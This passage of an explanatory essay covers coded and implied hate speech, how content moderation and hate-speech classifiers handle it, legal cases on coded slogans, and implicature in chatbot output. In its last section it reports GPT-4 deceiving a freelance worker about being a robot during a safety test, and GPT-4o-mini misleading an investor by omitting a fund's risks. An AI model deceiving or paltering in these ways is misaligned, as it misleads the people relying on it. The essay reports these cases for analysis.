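That is plausible, but the view counts don't establish it. TikTok may have limited or removed openly antisemitic posts before many people saw them. There were also only about 70 such posts to compare, 3% of the sample. The 19% includes posts that may not have been meant as antisemitic, since the category requires only that an antisemitic reading is possible. The researchers warn that the sample is deliberately unrepresentative and that searching by hashtag finds only what users chose to tag, so the figures don't measure how common antisemitism is on TikTok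 as a whole.

### Why a list is always late

Codes like these often begin in small forums. In *Lexical laundering* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026), Peter Benzoni traces how antisemitic slang moves from 4chan into mainstream feeds. He followed four expressions, two antisemitic and two neutral in themselves, across several platforms. He found that an expression can keep its original meaning for the in-group while that meaning becomes easier for everyone else to deny. New expressions appear faster than platforms can add them to blocklists, and many look harmless at first.

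The persona calculation shows why a coded phrase becomes easier to deny as it spreads. Hearing "wonder-working power" raised one listener's estimate that a politician was evangelical from 25% to 97%, because few other people said it. If the phrase became fashionable and other people said it half as often as evangelicals do, the same listener's estimate would rise only to 40%, even though evangelicals would still mean the same thing by it.

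Typically, a few people coin a code, others copy it, an outsider works out what it means and publishes the explanation, and the group moves on to another. A platform can't add the expression to its blocklist until somebody there understands it, usually after it has spread. One person can coin a replacement in a few seconds, but the platform then has to find it, interpret it and estimate how many innocent posts a ban would remove.

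Polari went through these stages slowly. In the 1960s the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne* featured two characters who spoke it, and millions of listeners picked up some of the words. It then fell out of use, though secrecy had also become less necessary after Parliament partially decriminalised sex between men in 1967.

After a code is exposed, the people it targets sometimes adopt it. In 2016 journalists reported that antisemites were putting triple parentheses around the names of Jews to single them out for abuse. Many Jewish Twitter users responded by putting them around their own names, so a filter that blocked the symbol would have blocked their posts too. Other codes hardly change after exposure. Neo-Nazis still use "88" decades after outsiders learned what it means, because a sign of membership doesn't have to be secret.

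The improvement in definitions from 44.7% to 90.3% suggests that a language model given recent posts can respond to new codes faster than a list can. But somebody still has to identify the expression and collect examples, and there won't yet be ten examples of a code that a few people have just invented.

### "86 47"

In May 2025 James Comey, a former FBI director, posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells that spelled "86 47". His caption was "Cool shell formation on my beach walk." He later removed the post, saying he hadn't realised that some people associated the numbers with violence. In April 2026 a federal grand jury in North Carolina indicted him on two felony charges for threatening President Trump.

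Nobody disputes that "47" refers to Trump, the 47th president. According to News From The States' *October trial date set for former FBI Director Comey* (2026), "86" is slang for cancelling something or getting rid of it. Restaurant staff use it when a dish runs out, and bartenders use it when they throw somebody out. Some people also use it to mean "kill". The case therefore depends more on an ordinary ambiguity than on a secret code, because getting rid of a president could mean election defeat, impeachment or assassination.

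Comey's lawyers argue that he was repeating a political slogan. According to PBS's *Comey says seashells post was political speech not a threat*, they told the court that thousands of items sold online carry the slogan and that protesters regularly display it. Techdirt, a blog scathing about the prosecution, reports that the government has quoted a novel by Comey as evidence and sought input from the former Mafia hitman Sammy Gravano.

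The two sides offer different kinds of evidence. The merchandise shows how people in general use the slogan, and if thousands of them mean "remove him from office", using it is weak evidence of a wish to have him killed. The novel is evidence about Comey himself, but even if it shows that he knew a violent sense of "86", it doesn't show that he had that sense in mind on the beach. His state of mind matters legally because the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors in threat cases must prove at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

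The judge moved the trial from July to 21 October 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Comey to delay '86 47' seashells trial* (2026). On 23 October the trial had still not started. In *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, Roberts (2026) thought the case "may well" go to trial, however comical it appeared.

### "Alice für Deutschland"

German law avoids some of this uncertainty by banning particular phrases. "Alles für Deutschland" ("Everything for Germany") was a slogan of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, whose members carried daggers engraved with the words. Section 86a of the criminal code bans the public use of such organisations' symbols and slogans. Björn Höcke, a former history teacher who leads the AfD group in Thuringia's state parliament, ended a campaign speech with the phrase in May 2021.

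In August 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) upheld his conviction. It accepted that the wording is harmless in itself, but held that the SA's adoption of the phrase as an identifying sign is decisive. It does not matter whether other people use the phrase innocently or whether the public recognises it. Much of the population did not recognise it in 2021, although the court noted that this can change quickly. The judges refused to consider the circumstances of each use when deciding whether something is a banned sign, because that would make the law less predictable.

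This literal-content rule works well for a fixed phrase with a documented history. The courts still had to establish that Höcke knew where the slogan came from. They relied partly on press coverage of two other AfD politicians who had used it, and partly on a book in which Höcke had recommended "smaller advances" to re-establish expressions from the Nazi period. The ban also exempts people who use a banned sign to reject what it stands for, as the German parliament's research service explains in *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025).

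Höcke tested the rule again in December 2023 by saying only "Alles für" and encouraging the audience to supply "Deutschland". A program that checked only his own words would have found no banned slogan. According to JURIST's *Germany court fines far-right politician for using Nazi slogan* (2024), a court in Halle fined him €16,900. That court, the Landgericht Halle (2025), has announced that both convictions are now final.

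AfD supporters have chanted "Alice für Deutschland" for Alice Weidel, the party's candidate for chancellor in 2025. Her first name sounds much like "alles", and critics hear the SA slogan "Alles für Deutschland". Her spokesman, Daniel Tapp, called the phrase harmless and fitting for a party with a candidate of that name, according to a press report in flyingpenguin's *German AfD Chant "Alice" After Being Fined for Chanting Nazi "Alles"*.

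Section 86a also covers signs confusingly similar to banned ones, as Jungle World points out, but no court appears to have decided whether the chant is one of them. Courts still enforce the ban on the original phrase, "Alles für Deutschland". In November 2026 a penalty against an AfD state legislator for posting it became final, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *AfD-Politiker Rau wegen "Alles für Deutschland"-Post verurteilt* (2026).

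Tapp's defence is stronger than most, because supporters of a candidate called Alice need no hidden reason to chant her name. But some of them may enjoy the chant because it comes so close to a crime, and they sound the same as those who only mean her name. Whether the chant is confusingly similar may also depend on the medium. Anyone can tell "Alice" from "Alles" on a poster, but in a recording of a shouting crowd, a listener may hear whichever word they expect. Transcription software has to output one word or the other before any filter can check the text.

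## What content moderation shows about rules on literal wording

A filter that cannot distinguish "Alice" from "Alles" can remove an innocent chant or let the SA slogan through. Rules on literal wording lead to the same two errors in ordinary text, because they miss hatred expressed in permitted words and prohibit harmless uses of banned ones. Researchers have measured both errors in automated moderation, and the Oversight Board has ruled on examples of each.

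### Hate speech without hateful words

Implicit hate speech demeans or threatens a protected group without a slur or an explicit statement, and it is harder to detect than explicit hate. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. They labeled 31% of the tweets as hateful, and about 7% of those as implicit. The researchers then further trained (fine-tuned) two open language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on four-fifths of the tweets and tested them on the rest. Both models had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 for explicit hate, but Llama 3 scored between 2 and 5 for implicit hate, depending on how the tweet conveyed its hostility.

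| How the tweet conveys hate | Share of implicit hate | Agreement between annotators (κ) | Llama 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 0.43 | 2 |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 0.55 | 4 |
| Other indirect means | 16% | 0.58 | 5 |

In one tweet that the model missed, the writer asks a group of clerics "what colour rope do you prefer". The annotators recognised this mock offer as a call to hang the clerics, but no word in it is hateful by itself. The researchers also had the models mark the words that made a tweet hateful. Llama 3 scored 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate, and when it failed on an implicit tweet, it usually marked nothing. Many of these tweets contain no hateful word to mark, because the hostility depends on an event or person that the reader has to know about.

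The differences between 2, 4 and 5 mean little, since the test contained only about 43 implicit tweets. The gap between these scores and 84 is much too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the training data, which had roughly 170 implicit examples and more than 2,000 explicit ones.

Some of the misses would be correct decisions on a real platform. Bokaei and colleagues count hostility towards political groups as hate, and about three-quarters of their hateful tweets have political targets. One tweet says that certain people should stop talking about religion now that they "hug Chávez's mother". It refers to Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who embraced Hugo Chávez's mother at the Venezuelan leader's funeral while he was Iran's president. Facebook's policy protects characteristics such as race and national origin, and a moderator applying it would probably leave this tweet up as mockery of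 a politician.

GPT-5, which received no extra training, scored 68 on hate as a whole, compared with 79 for Llama 3. Implicit tweets made up 22% of the hate that GPT-5 missed and 31% of what Llama 3 missed. Bokaei and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is better at finding implicit hate, but implicit tweets would also make up a smaller share of its misses if it missed more explicit hate. Both fine-tuned models missed a taunt about a key, the campaign symbol of former president Hassan Rouhani, but GPT-5 recognised it. GPT-5 also flagged a harmless sarcastic remark that Iran's nuclear deal was so great that people were still searching for its results.

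Hostile vocabulary is a poor guide to hate speech in Chinese too. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel* (2026) includes a Chinese test sentence saying that a woman who got promoted so fast must really know how to communicate with male bosses. The correct label for this remark is "hate", and for a gamer's obscene compliment to another player it is "no hate". Of the large models tested, including Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 did best on English posts and DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese ones.

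A detector can also learn patterns specific to one collection of posts instead of what makes a post hateful. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, trained small models on a collection of tweets that includes implicit hate. On other tweets from the same collection, the models had a macro-F1 of 76 to 78 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts). They scored 56 to 65 on Reddit posts and 52 to 61 on a collection that people built to challenge classifiers.

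These test collections contain far more hate than a real platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied a representative sample of 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No system they tested could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. The study doesn't separate implicit from explicit hate, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from indirect language.

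The specialised classifiers in the study were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a moderator who read the top 3,200 of 100,000 tweets would find about 145 of the roughly 290 hateful ones, or one in every 22 tweets read. Using a classifier this way is reasonable if people make the final decision, but Tonneau and colleagues estimate that it would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, given the number of moderators Twitter reported.

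### Telling a model that hate can be implicit

A platform that uses a language model can write its rule into the model's instructions and mention implicit hate there. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested the effect of such a mention by building definitions of hate speech from interchangeable parts. One part is the statement that hate speech can be implicit and use indirect or coded language, with irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the same definition without and with this part.

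| Model | HateCheck (sentences written to test particular abilities) | Learning from the Worst (sentences designed to be difficult) | Measuring Hate Speech (real social media posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 → 77.4 | 74.2 → 73.0 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.9 → 80.7 | 56.1 → 61.0 | 77.9 → 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 75.7 → 75.7 | 63.0 → 63.3 | 75.0 → 74.9 |

Adding a definition improved Mistral's results on all three collections, worsened Llama 3's on all three and hardly changed Flan-T5's. Llama 3 already flagged too many harmless posts, and the definition tended to make it flag more. These are small models, and larger ones may follow a definition better. Still, a platform can't assume a more complete rule will produce better decisions, so it has to test the rule with the model it will use.

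In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits when models classified reports of antisemitic incidents. Definitions helped most with incidents involving rhetoric, such as old antisemitic stereotypes, while labelled examples helped more with physical acts such as assault. This task is probably easier than judging posts, because a report usually explains what happened.

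### How far people agree

A model can only be right or wrong about a post if there is a correct answer, and researchers usually take the majority opinion of a few annotators as the answer. They measure how well the annotators agree with kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 if annotators agree as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. Correcting for chance can lower a score considerably. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images with cartoonish characters, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images but scored only 0.56 on a measure closely related to κ. They gave nearly all the images the same label, so chance would have produced about 91% agreement, and the corrected score is (0.960 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) ≈ 0.56. They disagreed mainly about ambiguous details, such as a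 choice of colour, and rarely about explicit ones, such as a noose.

The Persian annotators agreed with a κ of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on implicit hate. After a majority vote, 16% of the implicit tweets still needed discussion, compared with 6% of the explicit ones. When annotators disagreed about a cultural reference, it was mostly because some hadn't recognised it. With sarcasm, they often understood the joke but disagreed about whether it was hateful or just critical. Explaining a reference, such as one to Chávez's funeral, may settle the first kind of dispute, but more information won't necessarily settle the second.

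In part of the Twitter sample, 423 tweets were considered hateful by at least one of the three annotators, but only 103 by all three. The annotators were all women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for more than twenty years, and a more varied group would probably have agreed less.

Scoring a model against the majority's label therefore sometimes penalises it for matching a reasonable minority of annotators. This explains only a little of Llama 3's failure on implicit hate, because the annotators agreed far more often than chance would predict, while the model found only about 4% of the implicit tweets.

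### Harmless posts with forbidden words

A major Oversight Board case on over-removal concerns the Arabic honorific "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*, people also use it for those who die honourably or unexpectedly. Some extremists use it to praise people who died while committing terrorist attacks. Meta removed every post that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, even news reports and posts that condemned the person. In February 2023 it asked the Board whether to continue. According to Axios' *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024), Board members said Meta had admitted that the policy might wrongly remove "swathes of content".

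In March 2024 the Oversight Board called the ban disproportionate and told Meta to end it. It recommended that Meta stop presuming the word is praise, and remove a post containing it only if the post breaks another rule or includes a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. The Board says Meta agreed to adopt five of the seven recommendations in full and the others in part.

The new rule still depends largely on what a moderator can see in the post, so it is easier to apply than a rule about what the author meant by "shaheed". But people can still praise a killer without showing a weapon. CyberWell's *Shaheed* criticises the Board for loosening the policy on glorifying violence. The digital rights organisation SMEX welcomed the Board's opinion but objected that Meta's response was vague, left the thresholds for removal unclear and didn't commit the company to publishing its lists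 of banned terms and people.

Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is separate from de Kock and colleagues' study of extremist forums. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed.

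The models agreed poorly with the community's majority opinion, with κ between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly all the models agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the models' instructions.

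The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually can't determine from a post. WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots.

Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions. The models repeated phrases from the definitions even when they reached opposite conclusions. When told that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules, ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient.

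Older toxicity classifiers make the same mistake with slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found that they rated sentences with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic, but rated some sentences with drag slang such as "throw shade" just as highly. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) includes a mock insult from somebody who had been to six drag events in a week: "none of you cross dressers talk to me I need a BREAK". The researchers turned such posts into test sentences by replacing the term for the group with different slurs. A classifier that reacts only to the slur will treat a mock insult like this one as real abuse.

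People who criticise hate speech also risk having their posts removed. Melis and colleagues tested models on statements such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Llama 3, the best of their models overall, misclassified about 94% of them. Classifiers have also confused tweets that quoted hate with tweets that expressed it.

### Two posts with monkey emojis

The Oversight Board's decision *Emojis Targeting Black People*, published on 10 February 2026, concerns two posts that Meta had left up. It describes them in enough detail to show where each stage of moderation failed.

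A Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", and other text referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji.

The other post was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland in which someone was indignant that teenagers had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. The commenter didn't support the video's message, wanted the situation to "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" with all the monkeys "out in the street", using monkey emojis instead of the word "monkeys". The comment also included laughing emojis.

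| Stage | Brazilian post | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifier | Detected it as a possible violation, then judged that it broke no rule | Detected it as a possible violation, but couldn't confidently tell that it was in English and took no action |
| Reports | 12 users reported it, but Meta didn't give it priority for human review | 62 users reported it, but Meta didn't give it priority for human review |
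| Human reviewer, on appeal | Left it up | Left it up |
| After the Board chose the case | Meta removed it | Meta removed it |

Meta blamed the reviewers' mistakes on causes including ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and a failure to apply its guidance to emojis. A fault in its software had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Some of these failures have nothing to do with implied meaning, since a classifier that can't identify English would also have missed an explicit insult in the same comment.

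Meta's policy prohibits comparing Black people to apes or monkeys, but neither post mentioned Black people. The Board therefore had to work out whom each emoji stood for. In the Irish case, it reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The video is about an attack on a Black woman in the street.
2. The commenter rejects the video's message and looks forward to fun in the street.
3. The emojis take the place of a word for the people the commenter wants to have fun with, and in this conversation those are Black people.
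4. The laughing emojis and the phrase "glorious days ahead" show that the commenter isn't condemning the comparison.

To interpret the Brazilian post, the Board needed information from outside it. The labels and text suggest that the clubs are fighting over young Brazilian players as the men fight over the monkey. Many of those players are Black, and football fans have often used monkey chants and images against Black players, including Real Madrid's Vinícius Júnior. The Board concluded that the emoji in the caption reinforced the comparison between the players and the monkey.

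The reading of the Irish comment is convincing, because the emojis could hardly mean anything innocent in that conversation. The Brazilian case is harder. A fan could have chosen the clip because it shows two men fighting over something they both want, without thinking about what it was. The emoji makes this less likely, because it draws attention to the monkey. But the strongest evidence for the racist reading is what other football fans have done, and this fan may not have shared their intentions.

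A ban on the emoji would have caught both posts, along with many harmless ones. The Oversight Board looked at the 150 posts with the monkey emoji that got the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. Most often, the emoji accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users meant it as an insult and others used it to draw attention to racism. Others who appeared to be Black used it about themselves or as a joke. The search shows that the emoji alone is weak evidence of racism. It doesn't show how common the racist use is, because popular posts aren't a representative sample and abuse often appears in comments that few people like.

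Meta told the Board that it doesn't consider any emoji a violation in itself, and that its classifiers prioritise removing "only explicit" violations to limit wrongful takedowns. Meta deliberately accepts that this approach misses more posts. Since January 2025 it has also generally removed hateful posts only after a user or partner organisation reports them, and no longer on automated detection alone. Reports alone don't make up for the posts its classifiers miss, since the Irish comment stayed up despite 62 reports.

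Meta has begun to use large language models for a second opinion, mainly on content that another system has flagged for removal. This check can keep a harmless post from being removed, but it can't catch a hateful post that the first system didn't flag. Meta didn't use language models to review these two posts.

### From literal wording to reasonable understanding

The Board had been moving away from literal wording for several years. Its *Knin Cartoon* decision (2022) concerned a Croatian video based on the Pied Piper. Rats overrun the town of Knin until a piper drives them out, and they leave on a tractor. The video never mentions Serbs, but Knin was the centre of a Serb breakaway region until Croatian forces captured it in 1995, and many Serbs fled on tractors.

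Users reported the video 397 times, and Meta's reviewers repeatedly found that it broke no rule. After the Board took the case, Meta first said that the video violated the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter, and later that it violated the letter too. The Board suspected that the reviewers had been looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. It told Meta to make clear that the policy also prohibits implicit references to protected groups when people would reasonably understand them.

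Meta now has a broader rule of this kind. The introduction to its Community Standards says that Meta may remove content with "ambiguous or implicit language" if additional context allows it to reasonably understand that the content breaks the standards. A moderator applying this rule has to use evidence from the context to decide what the post conveys.

*Posts in Polish Targeting Trans People* (2024) concerns a picture of a curtain in the blue, pink and white stripes of the transgender flag, which a user in Poland posted with a short caption about curtains that hang themselves. The post named no group and didn't mention suicide directly, but the Board found that the flag identified trans people and that "hang themselves" was a call for them to kill themselves. The user's profile, which said "I am a transphobe", supported this reading. Eleven people had reported the post, but Meta left it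 up until the Board took the case. The Board thought that the policies were adequate but that Meta had failed to enforce them. It asked the company to tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group even if the picture contains no people.

Later that year, the Board used context to protect a phrase in its decision on posts that include "From the River to the Sea" (2024). The slogan, which appeared in three Facebook posts, refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean. Some people hear it as a call to destroy Israel, and others use it to support equal rights or a Palestinian state. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave the posts up because the slogan has several meanings and the posts contained no call for violence or exclusion. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the slogan glorified Hamas, whose 2017 charter uses similar words, unless a post clearly showed otherwise.

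As in its opinion on "shaheed", the Board's majority required other evidence in the post before treating an ambiguous expression as a violation. In the curtain and rats cases, the rest of the post supplied that evidence. The minority's presumption would have required the user to add something to the slogan to show that it was innocent.

### Can people follow a rule about implied meaning?

A serious objection to this approach is that it makes enforcement less predictable. A user can check a post against a list of banned words, but can't easily predict what a moderator will "reasonably understand" from it. Two moderators with different knowledge may also decide differently about the same post. International human rights law, which the Board applies to Meta, requires a rule to be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it. The rule must also give enforcers enough guidance that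 they don't have unlimited discretion.

In the monkey case, the Oversight Board found the rule clear enough as applied to the two posts. Meta's public standards list comparing Black people to apes as an example of prohibited content, and the comparison is a widely recognised insult. Meta's internal guidance also lists the monkey and banana emojis as possible ways of making it.

This is a good answer for comparisons to monkeys, but it doesn't cover every implied comparison. It's also unclear which posts convey the prohibited message. A user can know that Meta forbids comparing Black people to monkeys and still not know whether a clip from *The Hangover* will count as such a comparison, and users can't consult the internal guidance. Meta's general rule also doesn't specify whose understanding matters, whereas in Mugesera's case the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to consider the audience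 he was addressing.

The evidence on whether moderation rules are applied evenly is also mixed. In the Knin case, Meta changed its interpretation of its own policy. Chance and Chang found such large differences between moderation systems that one platform might allow a reclaimed slur while another removes it, just because they use different suppliers. The problem also affects rules on literal wording, because a system that flags every slur produces different results from one that doesn't.

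Unclear cases explain little of what Twitter missed. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online after five months. Of the tweets that all three annotators considered hateful, 20.4% had disappeared, compared with 21.3% of those that only one considered hateful. If moderators had been hesitating over ambiguous tweets, the first figure should have been higher, although the groups are too small to rule out a modest difference. Twitter was much more likely to remove scams than hate, which suggests that its priorities mattered more than the clarity of its rule.

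The Board held that a label or warning screen would not have been enough for the two posts with monkey emojis, but it encouraged Meta to explore milder measures in less certain cases. One is to warn users that a post may break the rules and let them reconsider it. This suits implied content because someone who didn't intend the hateful reading can rephrase the post, and Meta doesn't have to decide what they meant. Instagram already sends some users these warnings, but Meta couldn't tell the Board whether the Irish commenter had received one, because it keeps the relevant data for only 30 days.

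## Implied content in text written by AI

When the Oversight Board interpreted the monkey emojis, it could assume that a person had chosen them for some reason. There may be no person who chose the words of a chatbot's answer, but readers still draw conclusions from it as they would from a person's, and those conclusions can be false even if every sentence is true.

Acting as an adviser in a test, GPT-4o-mini wrote "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but left out the fund's high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If the returns really had been strong, an investor who had asked whether the fund was a safe place for her savings would probably conclude from this answer that it was fairly safe, but it isn't clear that anyone meant to convey that.

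### Whose meaning is it?

In Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if they think the hearer can work it out. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, points out that this requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, and he sees nothing in the design of chatbots that would justify attributing beliefs to them. If he is right, a chatbot can't implicate anything, and a person can't implicate anything to a chatbot either, because Grice's hearer also needs beliefs. Still, chatbots often respond as if they had understood what a person implied. In 2023 Connolly told a version of Anthropic's Claude that he had been delighted when a film's credits started rolling, and its reply treated this as a negative opinion of the film.

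Some philosophers think the problem affects literal meaning too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. On that view, the sentence about the fund is neither true nor false, so its literal truth can't be checked. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply with the case of a doctor who texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message he meant to send to his child. A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed instructions, so the words had a meaning that the doctor didn't have in mind. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meanings without any intention behind them, but their argument doesn't extend to what those sentences implicate.

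The implied content has three main candidate sources. One is the model itself. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the strongest version of this view, on which ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a more cautious case based on a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which had been instructed to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

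A similar note about hiding the fund's risks would be good evidence that the model was trying to mislead the investor. Without one, the model may have omitted the risks because raters liked cheerful answers. Developers train chatbots to produce text that human raters prefer, and Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees that this training favours one claim over another. Connolly also considers a proposal by Mitchell Green and Jan Michel that a machine doesn't need intentions, only objectives, which don't require consciousness. But Connolly notes that the objectives they describe don't include any thought about what the hearer will recognise, which Grice's definition requires.

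Another candidate is the developer or the user. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses an argument by Philip Nickel, who compares a machine to a daughter speaking on behalf of her father. The father is responsible for what she says. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also accept that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their behalf. If the fund's seller had instructed the chatbot not to mention risk, the seller would have misled the investor, just as it could have with a leaflet. The same is true of a user who asks a chatbot for sales copy, reads it and publishes it.

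A speaker is harder to identify if nobody gave such an instruction and nobody read the answer before the investor did. Engineers design the chatbot but don't decide the content of each reply. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots therefore create gaps in which nobody can rightly take the blame for a chatbot's output.

The remaining option is to define the implied content by what a reasonable reader would take from the text. *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice* (Bianchi, 2013) discusses Saul's variation on Grice's reference letter. Felix is good at both philosophy and typing. His teacher thinks he is applying for a typing job and writes a letter praising his typing, but the letter goes to a philosophy committee, which concludes that he is a poor philosopher. Saul calls this an "audience-implicature" and doesn't count it as a conversational implicature, since the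 teacher had no idea that anyone could draw that conclusion. The philosopher Marina Sbisà goes further and holds that an implicature is an inference that the text justifies, and that speakers can be wrong about what they have implicated. Bianchi replies that Grice's implicatures are always things a speaker means, so an inference the speaker didn't intend isn't one.

Bianchi is probably right about Grice. She also has a point about blame, because it would be unfair to accuse the teacher of insulting Felix. But Felix may lose the job either way. Sbisà's approach is more useful to someone who checks AI output before people read it, because the checker wants to prevent that kind of harm. By her standard, the answer about the fund is misleading because it gives an investor who asked about safety good reason to think the fund is safe. The checker needs to know the investor's question and what an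 ordinary investor would infer from the answer, but doesn't need a theory of machine minds. A court deciding whether to punish the seller would still have to ask what the seller knew and intended.

### Do models recognise what people imply?

Laura Ruis and colleagues titled an early study *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* (2022), where "zero-shot" means without being given examples. Connolly reports that models identified implicatures much better than chance but significantly less well than people. Ruis and colleagues gave the 2023 version a new title, which emphasized that the way developers fine-tune a model matters. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's interpretations closely matched people's on prompts written for the study, while smaller models did less well.

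In newer tests, the result depends heavily on the type of implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, gave models 271 remarks and asked whether a claim implied by each remark was true or false. The table gives the share of implied claims that people and the best model accepted.

| Type of implicature | Example | People | Best model |
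|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | "Some places nail them for tax" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Link between sentences in a newspaper | Researchers have studied the Fuji apple extensively, and there are strains that age as well as Granny apples. This implies that Fujis last as long. | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Reply in a short invented dialogue | "Do you need help with anything?" gets the answer that somebody else was looking for help | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
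| Remark in a real telephone conversation | "We're close to the golf course", implying that the family plays golf near home | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score on "some" does not show that the models inferred anything from the word, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 100% when the researchers removed the remark and asked only whether the implied claim was true.

On the real conversations, all the other leading models in the comparison scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The correct answer was always "true", so a model that rejected everything the speaker hadn't stated would score close to zero. The low scores therefore suggest that the models read too literally rather than answering at random. The scoring also slightly favoured people, who passed an item if they rated the implied claim above their own average rating, whereas a model had to choose "true"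 over "false".

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested cancellation. In the golf conversation, the speaker later adds, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time", which makes regular golf less likely. People accepted the implied claim and then became less confident in it in 72% of the real conversations, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning. The model detected 84% of the cancellations, compared with 92% for people, so its main difficulty was initially accepting the implied claim.

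*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested models by keeping a question the same and changing the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is an order to stop playing when a father asks his daughter while she is gaming. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it reveals that she hasn't done hers. Models chose among five interpretations. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, while people averaged 88%. The researchers chose these items partly because models and people had disagreed about them, so models would do better on a typical sample.

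Here the mistakes were often the opposite. In one scenario, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself" as the meaning. A judge model that checked posts for insults could therefore miss real insinuations and also flag insults that aren't there.

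Models may also have information about a speaker's purpose that doesn't affect their answers. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to tell whether people who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation. The classifiers worked for all six models, but three didn't reliably act on the distinction. For example, a user who shares a finished project hoping for appreciation might get a critique of the code. Test scores based on answers may therefore underestimate what developers could get from the same models. Companies have since released stronger models.

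### "Every damn time"

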